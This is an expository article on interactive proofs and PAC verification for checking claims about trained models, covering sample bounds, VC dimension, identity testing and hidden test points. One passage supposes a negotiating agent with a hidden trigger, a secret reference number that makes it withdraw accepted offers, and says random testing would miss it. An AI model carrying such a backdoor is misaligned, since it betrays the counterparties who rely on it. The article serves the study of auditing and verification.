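# Interactive proofs and PAC verification of machine-learned models

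## What a verifier can find out by testing a model alone

In an interactive proof for machine learning, a verifier with little data and computing power checks a claim about a trained model. It questions the prover, the party that makes the claim and may be lying, and does not have to trust the answers. The subject joins three lines of theoretical computer science. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defined the interactive proof. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) founded the theory of learning from examples now called PAC learning. *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, 1996) began the systematic study of property testing.

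In a lecture in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) asks whether a buyer should accept an offer of a model for $1,000,000. The seller advertises 80% accuracy on a validation set, which is a collection of cases with known answers that the seller kept out of training.

Now suppose a firm is about to negotiate with another company's automated agent. The company has given the firm the agent's weights and architecture, so the firm has a copy of the policy, the fixed function that picks an action in each situation. The company also says that the agent almost never withdraws an offer once the other side has accepted it. The firm wants to know how the policy will act, whereas the buyer wants to know how often a model is right. Both could start by running tests on their own, and the effort this takes is the baseline for every protocol in which the prover helps.

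### Estimating a rate

Write the model as a function h that turns an input x into an output h(x). Inputs come with correct answers y, and the pairs (x, y) arrive at random according to some distribution D. For a hospital that buys a diagnostic model, D describes the patients it will see and what is really wrong with them. The loss of h is the probability that it is wrong on such a pair:

L(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D.

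An accuracy of 80% is a loss of 0.20, measured on a particular distribution D. A seller whose validation set is full of patients who are easy to classify can truthfully report 80% while the hospital gets 60%.

The negotiating firm has no correct answers y to compare with, but it can put its question in the same form. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) uses a scoring rule that gives a mark to each input together with the model's output. The rule may be a short program or a panel of human judges. If the mark is 1 for "withdrew an accepted offer" and 0 otherwise, the company's claim is that the average mark over D is close to zero. The paper treats accuracy, harmlessness and several other audit criteria as averages of this kind.

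To estimate such an average, the verifier draws n independent cases from D, scores them and takes the mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the mean is more than ε away from the true rate is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For 95% confidence, the verifier sets this bound to 0.05 and solves for n, which gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²). An estimate to within 0.05 therefore takes 738 tests, and an estimate to within 0.01 takes 18,445. Halving ε quadruples the number of tests, but the number does not depend on the size of the model or the number of possible inputs.

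The estimate is *probably* (with confidence 1 − δ, here 95%) *approximately* (to within ε) *correct*, which is where PAC learning gets its name. No amount of random testing can remove the "probably" or the "approximately".

To turn the estimate into a decision, a buyer needs two thresholds. Suppose she wants to accept a model that is wrong 20% of the time and reject one that is wrong 25% of the time. The difference, 0.05, is the tolerance gap g. Her estimate must be accurate to within half the gap, which takes 2,952 tests by the same formula. In general, a verifier without help needs on the order of 1/g² tests. This is expensive when a specialist has to supply each correct answer. Testing is cheaper for the firm with the disclosed policy, because it can run the policy on its own machines and a program can detect a withdrawn offer.

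Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the model was fixed before the tests were drawn. An owner who knows the test cases can fit the model to them, and the score is then a poor measure of its performance on other inputs. Couteau and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the verifier collects her data after training has ended and that nobody changes the model afterwards. The assumption is easy to break by accident. If the buyer returns the cases the model got wrong and the seller sends back a repaired version, the buyer needs 738 new cases to measure it.

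Showing that failures are rare takes far fewer tests than estimating a failure rate precisely. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−pn). This drops below 0.05 once pn reaches about 3, so a verifier who sees no failure in n tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure bound the rate at one in a thousand, whereas estimating a rate to within 0.001 using Hoeffding's inequality takes about 1.8 million tests. If one of the n tests fails, the bound rises to roughly 4.7/n.

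All of these figures apply to situations drawn at random from D. Suppose the agent withdraws accepted offers only when a message contains one unusual reference number. The firm will run its three thousand tests, find no failures, and correctly conclude that failures are rare under D. But the company that built the agent knows the number and can make it appear whenever that is profitable.

### Comparing a model with the best of its class

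Shafer advises the buyer to compare the model with a benchmark. A score of 80% would be poor if an off-the-shelf method reached 95%, but excellent if the outcomes were mostly noise. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about a model with a loss of 15%, which could be excellent or very poor compared with its rivals.

The comparison needs a hypothesis class H, the set of candidate models that count as rivals. It might contain all decision trees up to some depth, or all settings of the weights in a given network. Let L(H) be the lowest loss that any member of H can reach. The claim of interest is then

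L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε,

that is, the model on offer is within ε of the best. Sometimes the buyer knows in advance that some member of H makes no errors at all. Then L(H) is zero, she only has to estimate L(h), and a number of tests of order 1/ε² settles the matter however large the class is. Usually nobody knows such a thing. Learning theorists call the general case *agnostic*, because it assumes nothing about how good the best candidate is, and here the buyer must estimate L(H) as well. That is a statement about every model in the class, including all those that nobody has trained.

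If H has N members and the verifier scores all of them on the same n examples, the chance that at least one of the N estimates is off by more than ε is at most N times Hoeffding's bound for a single estimate. For ε = 0.05, the number of examples needed rises from 738 for one candidate to 3,501 for a million. The increase is modest because n grows only with the logarithm of N. But most classes of interest are infinite, and this bound doesn't help with them.

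The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, takes its place. It measures how freely a class can label points. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labeling the points 0 or 1, some member of the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Suppose the candidates are the functions on a line that output 1 inside one interval and 0 outside it. These functions shatter any two points, because an interval can cover neither, only the left one, only the right one, or both. They cannot shatter three points, because no interval covers the outer two and misses the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. If each candidate may use up to d separate intervals, the same argument gives a VC dimension of 2d.

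For a class of VC dimension d, agnostic learning takes a number of random examples of the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

With that many examples, choosing the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample gives, with probability 1 − δ, a loss within ε of the best. Every strategy needs at least this order of examples, so the dependence on d is unavoidable. Estimating one model's loss takes about 1/ε² examples, and finding out by learning how good a model could have been takes d times as many. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that d can be arbitrarily large.

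Computation may limit a buyer more than data does. Valiant observed that if good cryptographic functions exist, then some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn, even for a learner who can ask for the function's value at points of its choice. A buyer with plenty of examples may still have no practical way to find the best candidate.

### A secret coin

The seller has presumably done this work already, or claims to have. A verifier would like to use what the seller knows without relying on the seller's honesty, and interactive proofs were invented for this kind of situation.

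Mathew's *Interactive Proofs* gives the example of a colour-blind person holding two apples that look the same to him. A friend says that one is red and the other green, but he suspects she is joking. He takes both apples into another room, flips a coin, and brings out the first apple if it lands heads and the second if it lands tails. Then he asks her which colour it is. If the colours differ, she answers correctly every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and whatever strategy she uses, she is wrong half the time. If she is lying, the probability that she answers correctly ten times in a row is 1/1024.

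The verifier in this story becomes convinced of something he could not have seen for himself. He relies on his friend's better eyesight, and the coin prevents her from cheating only because she cannot see how it lands. If she watched through the door, she could say "red" for the first apple and "green" for the second and pass every round, even with two identical apples. The same method works for the claim that no relabelling of the points turns one of two large networks into the other. Mathew's verifier secretly picks one network, scrambles its labels and asks which of the two it was.

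Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff made this into a general definition. The verifier has limited computing time and may flip coins in private. It exchanges messages with a prover whose computing power has no limit, and at the end it accepts or rejects. The exchange is an interactive proof if it meets two conditions:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with high probability.
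- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does.

Mathew sets "high probability" at two thirds. The exact figure hardly matters, because the verifier can make the error as small as it likes by repeating the protocol and taking a majority vote. Soundness is the more demanding condition because it covers every possible prover strategy, including those of provers with far more computing power than the verifier. The verifier therefore needs no assumptions about who the prover is or what it wants, and has to trust only its own random coin flips.

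In the 1989 definition, the verifier and the prover both have the complete input, such as the two networks. A buyer checking a claim about a machine-learned model, however, can only draw samples from the distribution D. In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues adapted the definition to that setting. Their version, PAC verification, requires a proof that the model's loss is close to the lowest in its class.

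### Testing for a property

Some claims about a model concern its structure more than its error rate. An owner might say that a policy depends on only three of its hundred inputs, or that it changes its decision at no more than d points along a price scale. Property testing deals with such claims. A property is defined as the set of functions that have it. The distance from a function f to the property is the smallest fraction of inputs, weighted by D, on which f would have to change to have the property. The function is ε-close to the property if this distance is at most ε, and ε-far otherwise.

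A tester must accept with probability at least two thirds if f has the property and reject with probability at least two thirds if f is ε-far from having it. It may give either answer for functions in between. This lets the tester use a small number of queries, since it never has to find the few inputs that separate a function with the property from one that nearly has it. It also means that a policy that passes may still break the claimed pattern on a small fraction of inputs.

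The price of a test depends heavily on how the tester may look at f. With random examples, chance selects the inputs and the tester receives them with their labels. With queries, the tester chooses an input and learns the value of f there. Valiant's 1984 paper already had both, as two routines named EXAMPLES and ORACLE. Balcan, Blais and colleagues (2011), in *Active Property Testing*, work out the difference for the unions of d intervals above:

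| Task | Labels needed, as d grows |
|---|---|
| Learning the function | order d |
| Testing, random examples only | order √d (for uniformly distributed inputs) |
| Testing, with a choice of which inputs to label | does not grow with d |

The tester in the last row can request labels only for inputs it has already drawn at random, which is more restrictive than querying any point on the line. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ labels for a distance of ε.

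A union of d intervals changes value at no more than 2d places, so two inputs very close together nearly always get the same label. Balcan and colleagues proved a converse, roughly that a function whose value changes this seldom between neighbouring inputs must be close to a union of d intervals. The tester therefore needs only to get labels for some pairs of neighbours and count disagreements. If it can choose the inputs, it can query such pairs directly. With only random labelled examples, it needs about √d draws before two fall close together, as in the birthday problem.

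Queries are not always available. Balcan and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a researcher can order an expensive test for any patient in the database but cannot ask whether the same patient would still be ill if she were ten years younger. Similarly, the buyer of a diagnostic model can run it on an invented patient, but no one can tell her the correct diagnosis. By contrast, the firm with the disclosed policy can query anywhere, because the function in question is the policy itself.

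Some properties take about as many labels to test as to learn, even when the tester can choose which inputs to label. A dictator function copies one of its n input bits and ignores the rest. If the tester can choose only among sampled inputs, telling dictator functions from random functions takes on the order of log n labels. That many labels is also enough to learn which bit the function copies.

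Testing also gets harder when the verifier must accept functions that are only close to having the property. The buyer faces this harder problem, since her model's rivals will seldom fit the data perfectly. For a class made of d threshold functions laid end to end, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a verifier with no prover needs d random examples, up to logarithmic factors, to tell whether the best loss in the class is below one level or above a higher one. That is almost as many as she would need to learn the class herself.

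## Proving that a model is nearly the best of its class

A buyer can estimate a model's own loss L(h) with few random examples, but finding L(H), the lowest loss in its class, can take her about d examples, where d is the VC dimension. The seller has usually done that work already. The question in PAC verification is how much of it the seller can save her if she believes nothing the seller sends without checking it.

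### The definition

In the setting of Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier and the prover each have their own access to the distribution D and their own private coins. In the simplest case both draw random examples, but the prover may have richer access. In their protocol for Fourier-sparse functions, for example, only the prover can make queries. The two exchange messages, and then the verifier either outputs a model h or rejects. Usually the prover proposes h in its first message, and the verifier outputs it if the rest of the exchange is convincing.

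The protocol comes with an accuracy ε, an error probability δ and a slack factor α, which is at least 1. It α-PAC verifies the class H if two conditions hold for every distribution D:

- Completeness: with the honest prover, the verifier outputs a model with L(h) ≤ α·L(H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: with any prover at all, the verifier outputs a model with L(h) > α·L(H) + ε with probability at most δ.

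With α = 1 this is the buyer's original claim. With α = 2 the verifier may accept a model that is wrong about twice as often as the best one. That is a modest concession if the best model has a loss of 0.02, but if the outcomes are so noisy that the best model has a loss of 0.30, the guarantee is useless, because it allows a loss of about 0.60 and a coin flip achieves 0.50.

As before, the prover has unlimited computing power, and here it may even know D exactly. Soundness limits only what the verifier accepts. A hostile prover can always cause a rejection by sending nonsense, so the model may still be good even if the verifier rejects.

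A protocol is *proper* if the verifier never outputs a model from outside H, which matters to a buyer who wants, say, a decision tree small enough to read. It is *doubly efficient* if the verifier and the honest prover each use a number of examples and a running time polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and parameters of the class such as d. Goldwasser and colleagues require this because a proof is useful only if an honest seller can feasibly produce it.

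Double efficiency rules out many real sellers. Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, point out that many popular learning algorithms work well but have no proof that they come close to the best of a class. A seller who uses one may have an excellent model and still be unable to show that it is nearly the best in the class. They therefore also define a weaker claim, that a model does as well as a named algorithm would.

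### Why a proof of correct training does not settle it

Cryptographic protocols let a company prove that it ran a given program correctly on given data, so a seller could prove that it ran the agreed training code to the end. Goldwasser and colleagues explain why this would not show the buyer that the model is nearly the best of its class. The training data may have been skewed, by design or by accident, and a correct run on skewed data gives a poor model. Even with good data, a neural network can get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although much better settings exist elsewhere.

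A proof of training shows where a model came from but not how good it is. A PAC verifier checks only whether the model is close to the best in its class, so it would accept such a model even if the seller had found it by guessing.

### When the best model is nearly perfect

Suppose the buyer sets ε = 0.10 and knows that some model in the class has a loss of at most 0.05. An honest seller can offer such a model, and any model with a loss of at most 0.10 is within ε of the best. The buyer therefore only has to distinguish a loss of 0.05 from one of 0.10, a tolerance gap of 0.05, so the 2,952 tests from the earlier calculation are enough.

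The number of examples the buyer needs does not depend on the size of the class, just as when the best model makes no errors. Even in that case, learning the class takes on the order of d/ε examples, so the number of examples the buyer can save by verifying a model instead of learning one grows without limit as d increases.

Without such knowledge, a measured loss of 0.15 could again be excellent or very poor, and any seller can claim that the outcomes are noisy and that nobody could do better. A seller can show that L(H) is low by producing one good model from the class, but showing that it is high requires proving that every model in the class has a high loss. A dishonest seller also gains by exaggerating L(H). The verifier therefore needs a way to check a lower bound on L(H).

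### A certificate for one cut-off

Goldwasser and colleagues call a message that makes such a check possible a *certificate of loss*. They begin with threshold functions, which output 0 below some point on a line and 1 from that point on.

Suppose the negotiating agent from the previous section sells a product, and the firm is looking for a rule of thumb that predicts which offers the agent accepts. Offers come at ten equally likely price levels.

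| Offer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | refuses | accepts | refuses | refuses | refuses | accepts | accepts | accepts | refuses | accepts |

The label y is now the agent's own answer, and H contains the rules of the form "the agent accepts every offer of t or more and refuses the rest". The company recommends t = 6. This rule is wrong at offers 2 and 9, so its loss is 0.20, which the firm can confirm by testing. The firm also wants to know whether the company knows a better cut-off and has not disclosed it.

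The company's certificate consists of two prices a and b, with a no greater than b, and a claim about two probabilities:

- A is the probability of an offer below a that the agent accepts.
- B is the probability of an offer of b or more that the agent refuses.

With a = b = 6, A covers offer 2 and B covers offer 9, so each is 0.10. If a cut-off t is at least a, the rule predicts a refusal for every offer below a and is wrong on everything that A covers. If t is less than a, it is also less than b, so the rule predicts an acceptance for every offer from b upwards and is wrong on everything that B covers. Every cut-off therefore has a loss of at least 0.10. The firm only has to estimate A and B from random examples to be convinced of this.

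The true lowest loss here is 0.20, but the certificate proves only that it is at least 0.10. Other choices of a and b do no better, because A covers at most offer 2 if a is 6 or less, and B covers at most offer 9 if a is greater than 6. The certificate can be exact on other data. If the agent accepted offers 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the best cut-off would again have a loss of 0.20. The certificate a = 4, b = 5 would prove that no cut-off does better, because A would cover offers 2 and 3 and B would cover offers 5 and 6.

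Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some certificate reaches at least half of L(H) if the distribution is continuous. The errors of the best cut-off t are the accepted offers below t and the refused offers from t upwards, which together have probability L(H). If the two kinds are equally likely, a = b = t works. If the accepted offers below t are more likely, a can move down from t until the accepted offers below a have probability exactly L(H)/2. Between a and t, refused offers must be at least as likely as accepted ones, because otherwise a would have been a better cut-off than t. So b can also move down from t, without passing a, until B reaches L(H)/2. The opposite case is symmetrical.

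A false certificate is easy to catch. Suppose the company wants high bids and recommends t = 10, a rule with a loss of 0.40. To get it accepted at a slack factor of 2, the company must claim that A and B are both about 0.20. But for any a and b it names, at least one of these probabilities is actually 0.10 or less. With 738 random examples, the firm can measure either probability to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, which is enough to tell 0.10 from 0.20.

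For models that use a single cut-off, the company's help saves the firm almost no examples. This class has VC dimension 1, so the firm could find the best cut-off by itself with about as many examples as it needs for the check.

### Many cut-offs at once

Now let the agent sell d products, each with its own price scale and cut-off. The class has VC dimension d, and learning it takes on the order of d/ε² examples. A certificate for the class is a list of certificates, one per product. The certificate for product i consists of a pair of prices and the claim that A and B for that product both equal some number ℓᵢ. Errors on different products add up, so if the claims are true, every combination of cut-offs has a loss of at least ℓ, the sum of the ℓᵢ.

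The firm now has 2d probabilities to check. Estimating them all would take on the order of d examples and save nothing. But the company has already stated what they should be, and checking a stated distribution takes less data than estimating an unknown one.

The firm sorts each random example into one of 2d + 1 bins, with two for each product and one for all the examples that the certificate does not cover. It must then decide whether its examples fall into the bins with the probabilities that the certificate assigns to them. This is *identity testing*, in which the tester has a full description of a reference distribution and samples from an unknown one. The tester must accept if the two are the same and reject if they are more than ε apart. The usual measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set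 of outcomes.

For n possible outcomes, identity testing takes on the order of √n/ε² samples. The tester works by counting repeated outcomes. Suppose that the reference distribution is uniform over 10,000 outcomes and the real one is uniform over an unknown 5,000 of them. A sample of 1,000 contains nearly 500,000 pairs. About 50 of those pairs should match if the sample comes from the reference distribution, and about 100 if it comes from the real one, a difference far too large to be chance. The tester can therefore reject the reference after seeing at most a tenth of the outcomes, without identifying which half is missing.

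The protocol is a single message from the company to the firm, containing the company's rule h, the certificate and the total ℓ. The firm estimates L(h) and rejects if the estimate is clearly above 2ℓ. It then runs the identity test on the certificate. If both checks pass, the firm can be confident that L(h) is at most 2ℓ + ε/2 and that every rule in the class has a loss of at least ℓ − ε/4. Together these bounds give L(h) ≤ 2·L(H) + ε, which is PAC verification with a slack factor of 2. The company must commit to its message without seeing the firm's examples.

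Goldwasser and colleagues ruled out two ways to get this saving without a prover. The lower bound for testing, mentioned earlier, shows that a tester cannot estimate L(H) from few examples. They also proved that a learner allowed a factor of 2 could serve as a tester, so it too needs on the order of d/log d examples.

Their argument for the tester rests on the problem of estimating, from samples of an unknown distribution over d items, how many of the items ever occur. Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant showed in 2010 that this takes on the order of d/log d samples, even when every item that occurs has a probability of at least 1/d. The problem becomes one about cut-offs if each item is a product and a coin flip decides how each example is generated. On heads, the example is a low offer that the agent accepted, for a product drawn from the unknown distribution. On tails, it is a high offer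 that the agent refused, for a product picked uniformly. If a product has both kinds of example, any cut-off must get one of them wrong, and the best cut-off gets the less likely one wrong, which has probability 1/(2d). A product that has only refusals adds no loss. The lowest loss is therefore the number of occurring items divided by 2d, so estimating it takes as many samples as the counting problem does.

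The burden of the protocol falls mostly on the company. An identity test may reject a reference that is only slightly inaccurate, so the honest company has to state the probabilities very precisely. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as d³ and is far larger than the number needed just to learn the cut-offs.

The verifier's bound, on the order of √d·log d/ε⁶, also grows steeply as ε shrinks. For ε = 0.1, it falls below the learning cost d/ε² only when d exceeds a hundred million, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues expected a better test to reduce ε⁶ to ε². As it stood, the result established a gap only for classes much larger than a buyer is likely to need.

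### How far a prover's help can go

The saving in this example is about a square root. Until 2023, nobody had ruled out that a verifier for some other class might need only log d examples. Mutreja and Shafer then proved that, for every class of VC dimension d, a verifier that must work for all distributions needs on the order of √d/ε² random examples.

In their proof, the inputs are spread evenly over d points that the class shatters, and the labels follow one of two distributions. In the first, every label is a fair coin flip, so all models have a loss of exactly 1/2, and the honest prover must be able to get one of them accepted. In the second, each point has a more likely label, chosen at random beforehand, which appears with probability 1/2 + ε. Because the class shatters the points, it contains the model that assigns every point its more likely label, with a loss of 1/2 − ε. A dishonest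 prover in the second case can send the same messages that the honest prover sends in the first and offer a model that ignores the more likely labels, so the verifier can tell the two cases apart only from its own examples.

The verifier learns nothing from seeing a point once, because each point's favoured label is chosen at random. When the same point appears twice, the two labels agree with probability 1/2 in the first world, where labels are fair coin flips, and 1/2 + 2ε² in the second, where the favoured label appears with probability 1/2 + ε. Suppose d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1. Among 10,000 examples, about 5,000 pairs share a point. About 2,500 of these pairs agree in the first world and about 2,600 in the second, and chance typically shifts these counts by only about 35. With 1,000 examples, there are about 50 such pairs, too few to distinguish an expected 25 agreements from 26. The bound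 √d/ε² is 10,000 here, while learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples, or a million.

Mutreja and Shafer also gave a protocol that reaches the square root with no slack factor, for the unions of d intervals from the previous section. The prover sends a summary of the data instead of a certificate of loss. To make the summary, the prover divides the line into d/ε stretches, each of probability ε/d, and states how often each label occurs in each stretch. The verifier runs an identity test on this table. If the table passes, the verifier can use it to work out how well any union of d intervals could do, without further examples.

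Such a coarse table is enough because a union of d intervals has at most 2d endpoints. At most 2d stretches therefore contain an endpoint, and their total probability is at most 2ε. The function is constant on every other stretch, so the table gives its loss there. Because the table has only about d/ε outcomes, the verifier's identity test takes on the order of √(d/ε)/ε² examples, which is √d/ε^2.5. Leaving constants aside, this is fewer than learning needs once d exceeds 1/ε. That threshold is 10 in the example where it was a hundred million for the certificates. The honest prover needs on the order of d²/ε⁴ examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

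The same technique also works for the d cut-offs. The factor of 2 came from a limitation of the certificates, and the cut-off problem can be verified without it.

### A class for which help is worth almost nothing

A prover can always send a complete table of the distribution, and the verifier can test it with on the order of √N examples, where N is the number of possible inputs. If the class shatters all the inputs, then N equals the VC dimension d, and the verifier needs on the order of √d examples instead of d. If N is much larger than d, this advantage may disappear, as it does for a class that Goldwasser and colleagues built.

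One class consists of randomly chosen functions over a set of order d² inputs, each of which outputs 1 on exactly half of the inputs. Its VC dimension is about d, up to a logarithmic factor, so a learner needs roughly d examples. A proper verifier with α = 1 provably also needs on the order of d random examples, whatever access to the data the prover has.

For example, suppose every correct label is 1 and the verifier does not know how likely each input is. If all inputs are equally likely, every function in the class is wrong half the time, so all are equally good and the honest prover must be able to get one accepted. If instead the only inputs that occur are those on which a particular function f outputs 1, then f makes no errors. Every other function is wrong at least a quarter of the time, because the construction ensures that no two functions share more than three quarters of their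 1s. A dishonest prover can then behave as if all inputs were equally likely and offer a function other than f.

The verifier can detect the deception only from repeated inputs, which are twice as common when half of the inputs never occur. With N inputs, repeats start to appear after about √N draws, and √N is on the order of d. Before then, many functions in the class fit everything the verifier has seen, and the proposed one is almost certainly not f.

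In the second situation, the lowest loss in the class is zero. A verifier that knew this would be in the easy case and would detect the wrong function after a few tests. The verifier needs so many examples only because it does not know the lowest loss.

Properness also matters in this example. A verifier that could go outside the class would output the function that is always 1 and be right every time. A buyer who cares only about accuracy might therefore do better than the result suggests, but one who needs a model of a particular form cannot go outside the class.

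### Verification as a kind of identity test

Whether the prover sends certificates or a table, the verifier runs an identity test. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) works out how closely verification and identity testing are related. It starts from the observation that the verifier only needs the prover's description of the data to give the right loss for every model in the class, even if some details are wrong.

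This leads them to a weaker notion of distance. Fix a class F of functions with outputs 0 and 1. The *fooling distance* between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference that any function in F can detect:

dist(P, Q) = the maximum, over f in F, of |Pr[f = 1 under P] − Pr[f = 1 under Q]|.

If F contains all functions, this distance is the total variation distance. If F is small, two distributions can differ in many ways and still be at distance zero. For example, take a set of medical records from patients with a disease. Testing whether the records look like a random draw from the population in every respect would take an impractically large number of records, but far fewer are enough to test whether some simple decision tree picks out an over-represented subgroup.

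Bun and colleagues show that an identity test of this kind gives a verification protocol:

1. The prover sends a complete description D′ of the data and a model h.
2. The verifier computes the lowest loss that the class can reach under D′, which takes no examples because D′ is fully known. It rejects if h does not reach that loss.
3. The verifier tests its own random examples against D′, and outputs h if the test passes.

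If the test passes, then with high probability every model's loss under D′ is within ε/2 of its real loss. Since h has the lowest loss under D′, its real loss is at most ε above the lowest real loss in the class. The test in step 3 has to compare inputs and labels together, and Bun and colleagues show how to build it from a test on inputs alone. If that simpler test needs m examples, the verifier needs 2m plus on the order of 1/ε² more.

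Bun and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that a verification protocol can be turned into a tester. The tester runs both the honest prover and the verifier. It gives the prover examples from a reference distribution in which the labels are fair coin flips, and it gives the verifier examples from the unknown distribution. If the two distributions match, the verifier will accept a model that is wrong half the time. If some model in the class can predict the unknown distribution's labels better than chance, a sound verifier must reject or output a model that is right noticeably more than half the time. The argument generalizes Mutreja and Shafer's, but it yields tests only for reference distributions with coin-flip labels, which is why Bun and colleagues call the equivalence "mild".

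A known identity test for unions of k intervals now gives a verification protocol that uses on the order of √k/ε² examples. This improves on the earlier ε^−2.5 dependence and matches the lower bound in both k and ε. A test for unions of k disjoint rectangles gives the first protocol for that class, in any fixed number of dimensions. The number of examples it needs grows as k^(6/7), up to logarithmic factors. The rectangle result is only of theoretical interest for now, because the exponent of 1/ε in the underlying test grows as n²·2^(2^(n+1)) in n dimensions, which is already 1,024 when n = 2.

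Lower bounds for verification also give lower bounds for identity testing. For any class of VC dimension d, a tester that works for every reference distribution needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, and on the order of d/ε² are always enough. Unions of intervals are at the bottom of this range and the class of random balanced functions is close to the top, so the VC dimension alone does not determine how many examples verification needs.

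Bun and colleagues also bound the number of examples the verifier needs when the inputs are supposed to follow a particular known distribution. The bound uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best member of a class can match random labels on m random inputs. The complexity is 1 if some member can always match them perfectly, and close to 0 if none does better than chance. If it is still above 4ε at a sample size m, and m is at least on the order of 1/ε⁴, the verifier needs on the order of √m examples. Their upper bound of this type can be as large as roughly the square of the lower bound, and they leave open what determines the exact number.

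These counts concern only the verifier's examples. In the general protocol, Bun and colleagues put no limit on the prover's work or on the length of the description D′, though they suspect that specific classes have efficient versions. The verifier's computation is also unlimited, and it finds the lowest loss under D′ by checking every function in the class. There are fast ways to find this minimum for unions of intervals, but for a class such as all settings of a large network's weights, step 2 would be infeasible however few examples step 3 needed.

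## Catching false answers with hidden test points

In the protocols so far, the prover describes the data and the verifier runs a statistical test on the description. If each input has one correct label that the prover can look up, the verifier can use a simpler check. It sends the prover a long list of inputs to label and already knows the labels of some of them. The prover cannot tell which ones, so any false label may be caught.

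Suppose a hospital wants a laboratory to supply diagnoses for 10,000 patient records, 60 of which the hospital's own specialists have already diagnosed. The hospital shuffles those 60 in among the others, sends all 10,000, and compares the laboratory's answers on the 60 with its own. If the laboratory gives false diagnoses for 5% of the records, each of the 60 has a 5% chance of being among them. The chance that none of the 60 gets a false diagnosis is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 0.046, so the hospital has about a 95% chance of discovering the fraud.

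In general, if a prover falsifies a fraction q of its answers and the list contains k hidden test points, the verifier catches it with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

Choosing which answers to falsify doesn't help the prover, because the hidden points could be anywhere on the list. The length of the list doesn't matter either, so sixty hidden records give the same protection among 10,000 records as among a million. To catch a prover that falsifies a fraction q of the answers with 95% confidence, the number of hidden points k has to be about 3/q.

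The method does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. A laboratory that falsifies only ten of the 10,000 diagnoses goes undetected 94% of the time. The verifier can therefore use the answers only for purposes that tolerate a small share of errors.

The hidden points must also look like the rest. If the 60 diagnosed patients were all over seventy, the laboratory could work carefully on patients over seventy and make up the results for everyone else.

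### Learning from labels that the prover collects

Goldwasser and colleagues use this idea to learn a model from labels that the prover collects, and call it *query delegation*. It suits a verifier for whom inputs are cheap and labels are expensive. The verifier wants a model whose loss is within ε of the best in a class, and proceeds as follows:

1. It obtains k labelled examples, with k = 4·ln(2/δ)/ε, and as many unlabelled inputs as a learner would need.
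2. It shuffles them all together and sends them to the prover without labels.
3. The prover labels everything.
4. The verifier rejects if any answer contradicts one of its k labels. Otherwise it picks the model in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the whole list.

For ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, k is 148. A learner without help would need on the order of a million labels for a class of VC dimension 10,000.

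The value of k ensures that a prover who falsifies more than a fraction ε/4 of the labels almost always fails the check. If the prover falsifies no more than that, the false labels change any model's measured loss by at most ε/4, and the list is long enough that sampling error adds at most another ε/4. Every measured loss is then within ε/2 of the true one, so the chosen model's loss is within ε of the best.

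This is much larger than a square-root saving. It is consistent with Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound of √d/ε² because their proof uses inputs whose labels vary from draw to draw, whereas here each input has a fixed label. The fixed-label assumption matters in practice because if competent specialists disagree about a tenth of the patients, an honest laboratory will contradict some of the hospital's 60 diagnoses and fail the check.

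Sending the whole list takes a lot of communication, so Goldwasser and colleagues shorten the message. The verifier hides each known input at a secret position in a separate chain of inputs. It sends only the start of each chain and a short random seed, from which the prover generates the rest. If the prover puts all its false answers into a few chains, it only raises its risk of being caught, and the detection formula still holds. In another version, the verifier can look up labels itself. The prover publishes its labels for a public list of random inputs, and anyone can later recompute k of them, chosen at random.

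Query delegation reduces the number of labels the verifier needs but not its computation, since the verifier still has to run the learning algorithm. For some classes, no known algorithm learns efficiently from random examples, however many labels are available.

### Functions as sums of parities

Suppose the company with the negotiating agent had kept the weights private, and the firm had only a log of the agent's decisions on randomly generated cases. Each case consists of n yes-or-no facts, written as a string of n bits. The firm wants to know which combinations of facts drive the decisions.

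For any set T of bits, the *parity* of T is 1 if an odd number of the bits in T are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are 2ⁿ parities on n bits, one for each set. The *Fourier coefficient* of a function f at T is the share of inputs on which f agrees with the parity of T minus the share on which they differ. A coefficient of 1 means that f is the parity, −1 that it is always the opposite, and 0 that they agree on exactly half of the inputs.

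Take an agent that accepts an offer exactly when the customer is a returning one and pays in advance:

| Set T | Share of inputs where f agrees with the parity | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| no facts (parity always 0) | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| returning | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| pays in advance | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| returning, pays in advance | 1/4 | −0.5 |

Every other set contains an irrelevant fact, so its parity agrees with f exactly half the time and its coefficient is 0. The squares of the four coefficients add up to 1, as the squares of all the coefficients do for every function with two possible outputs. So at most 1/τ² sets can be *heavy*, meaning that their coefficient has size τ or more.

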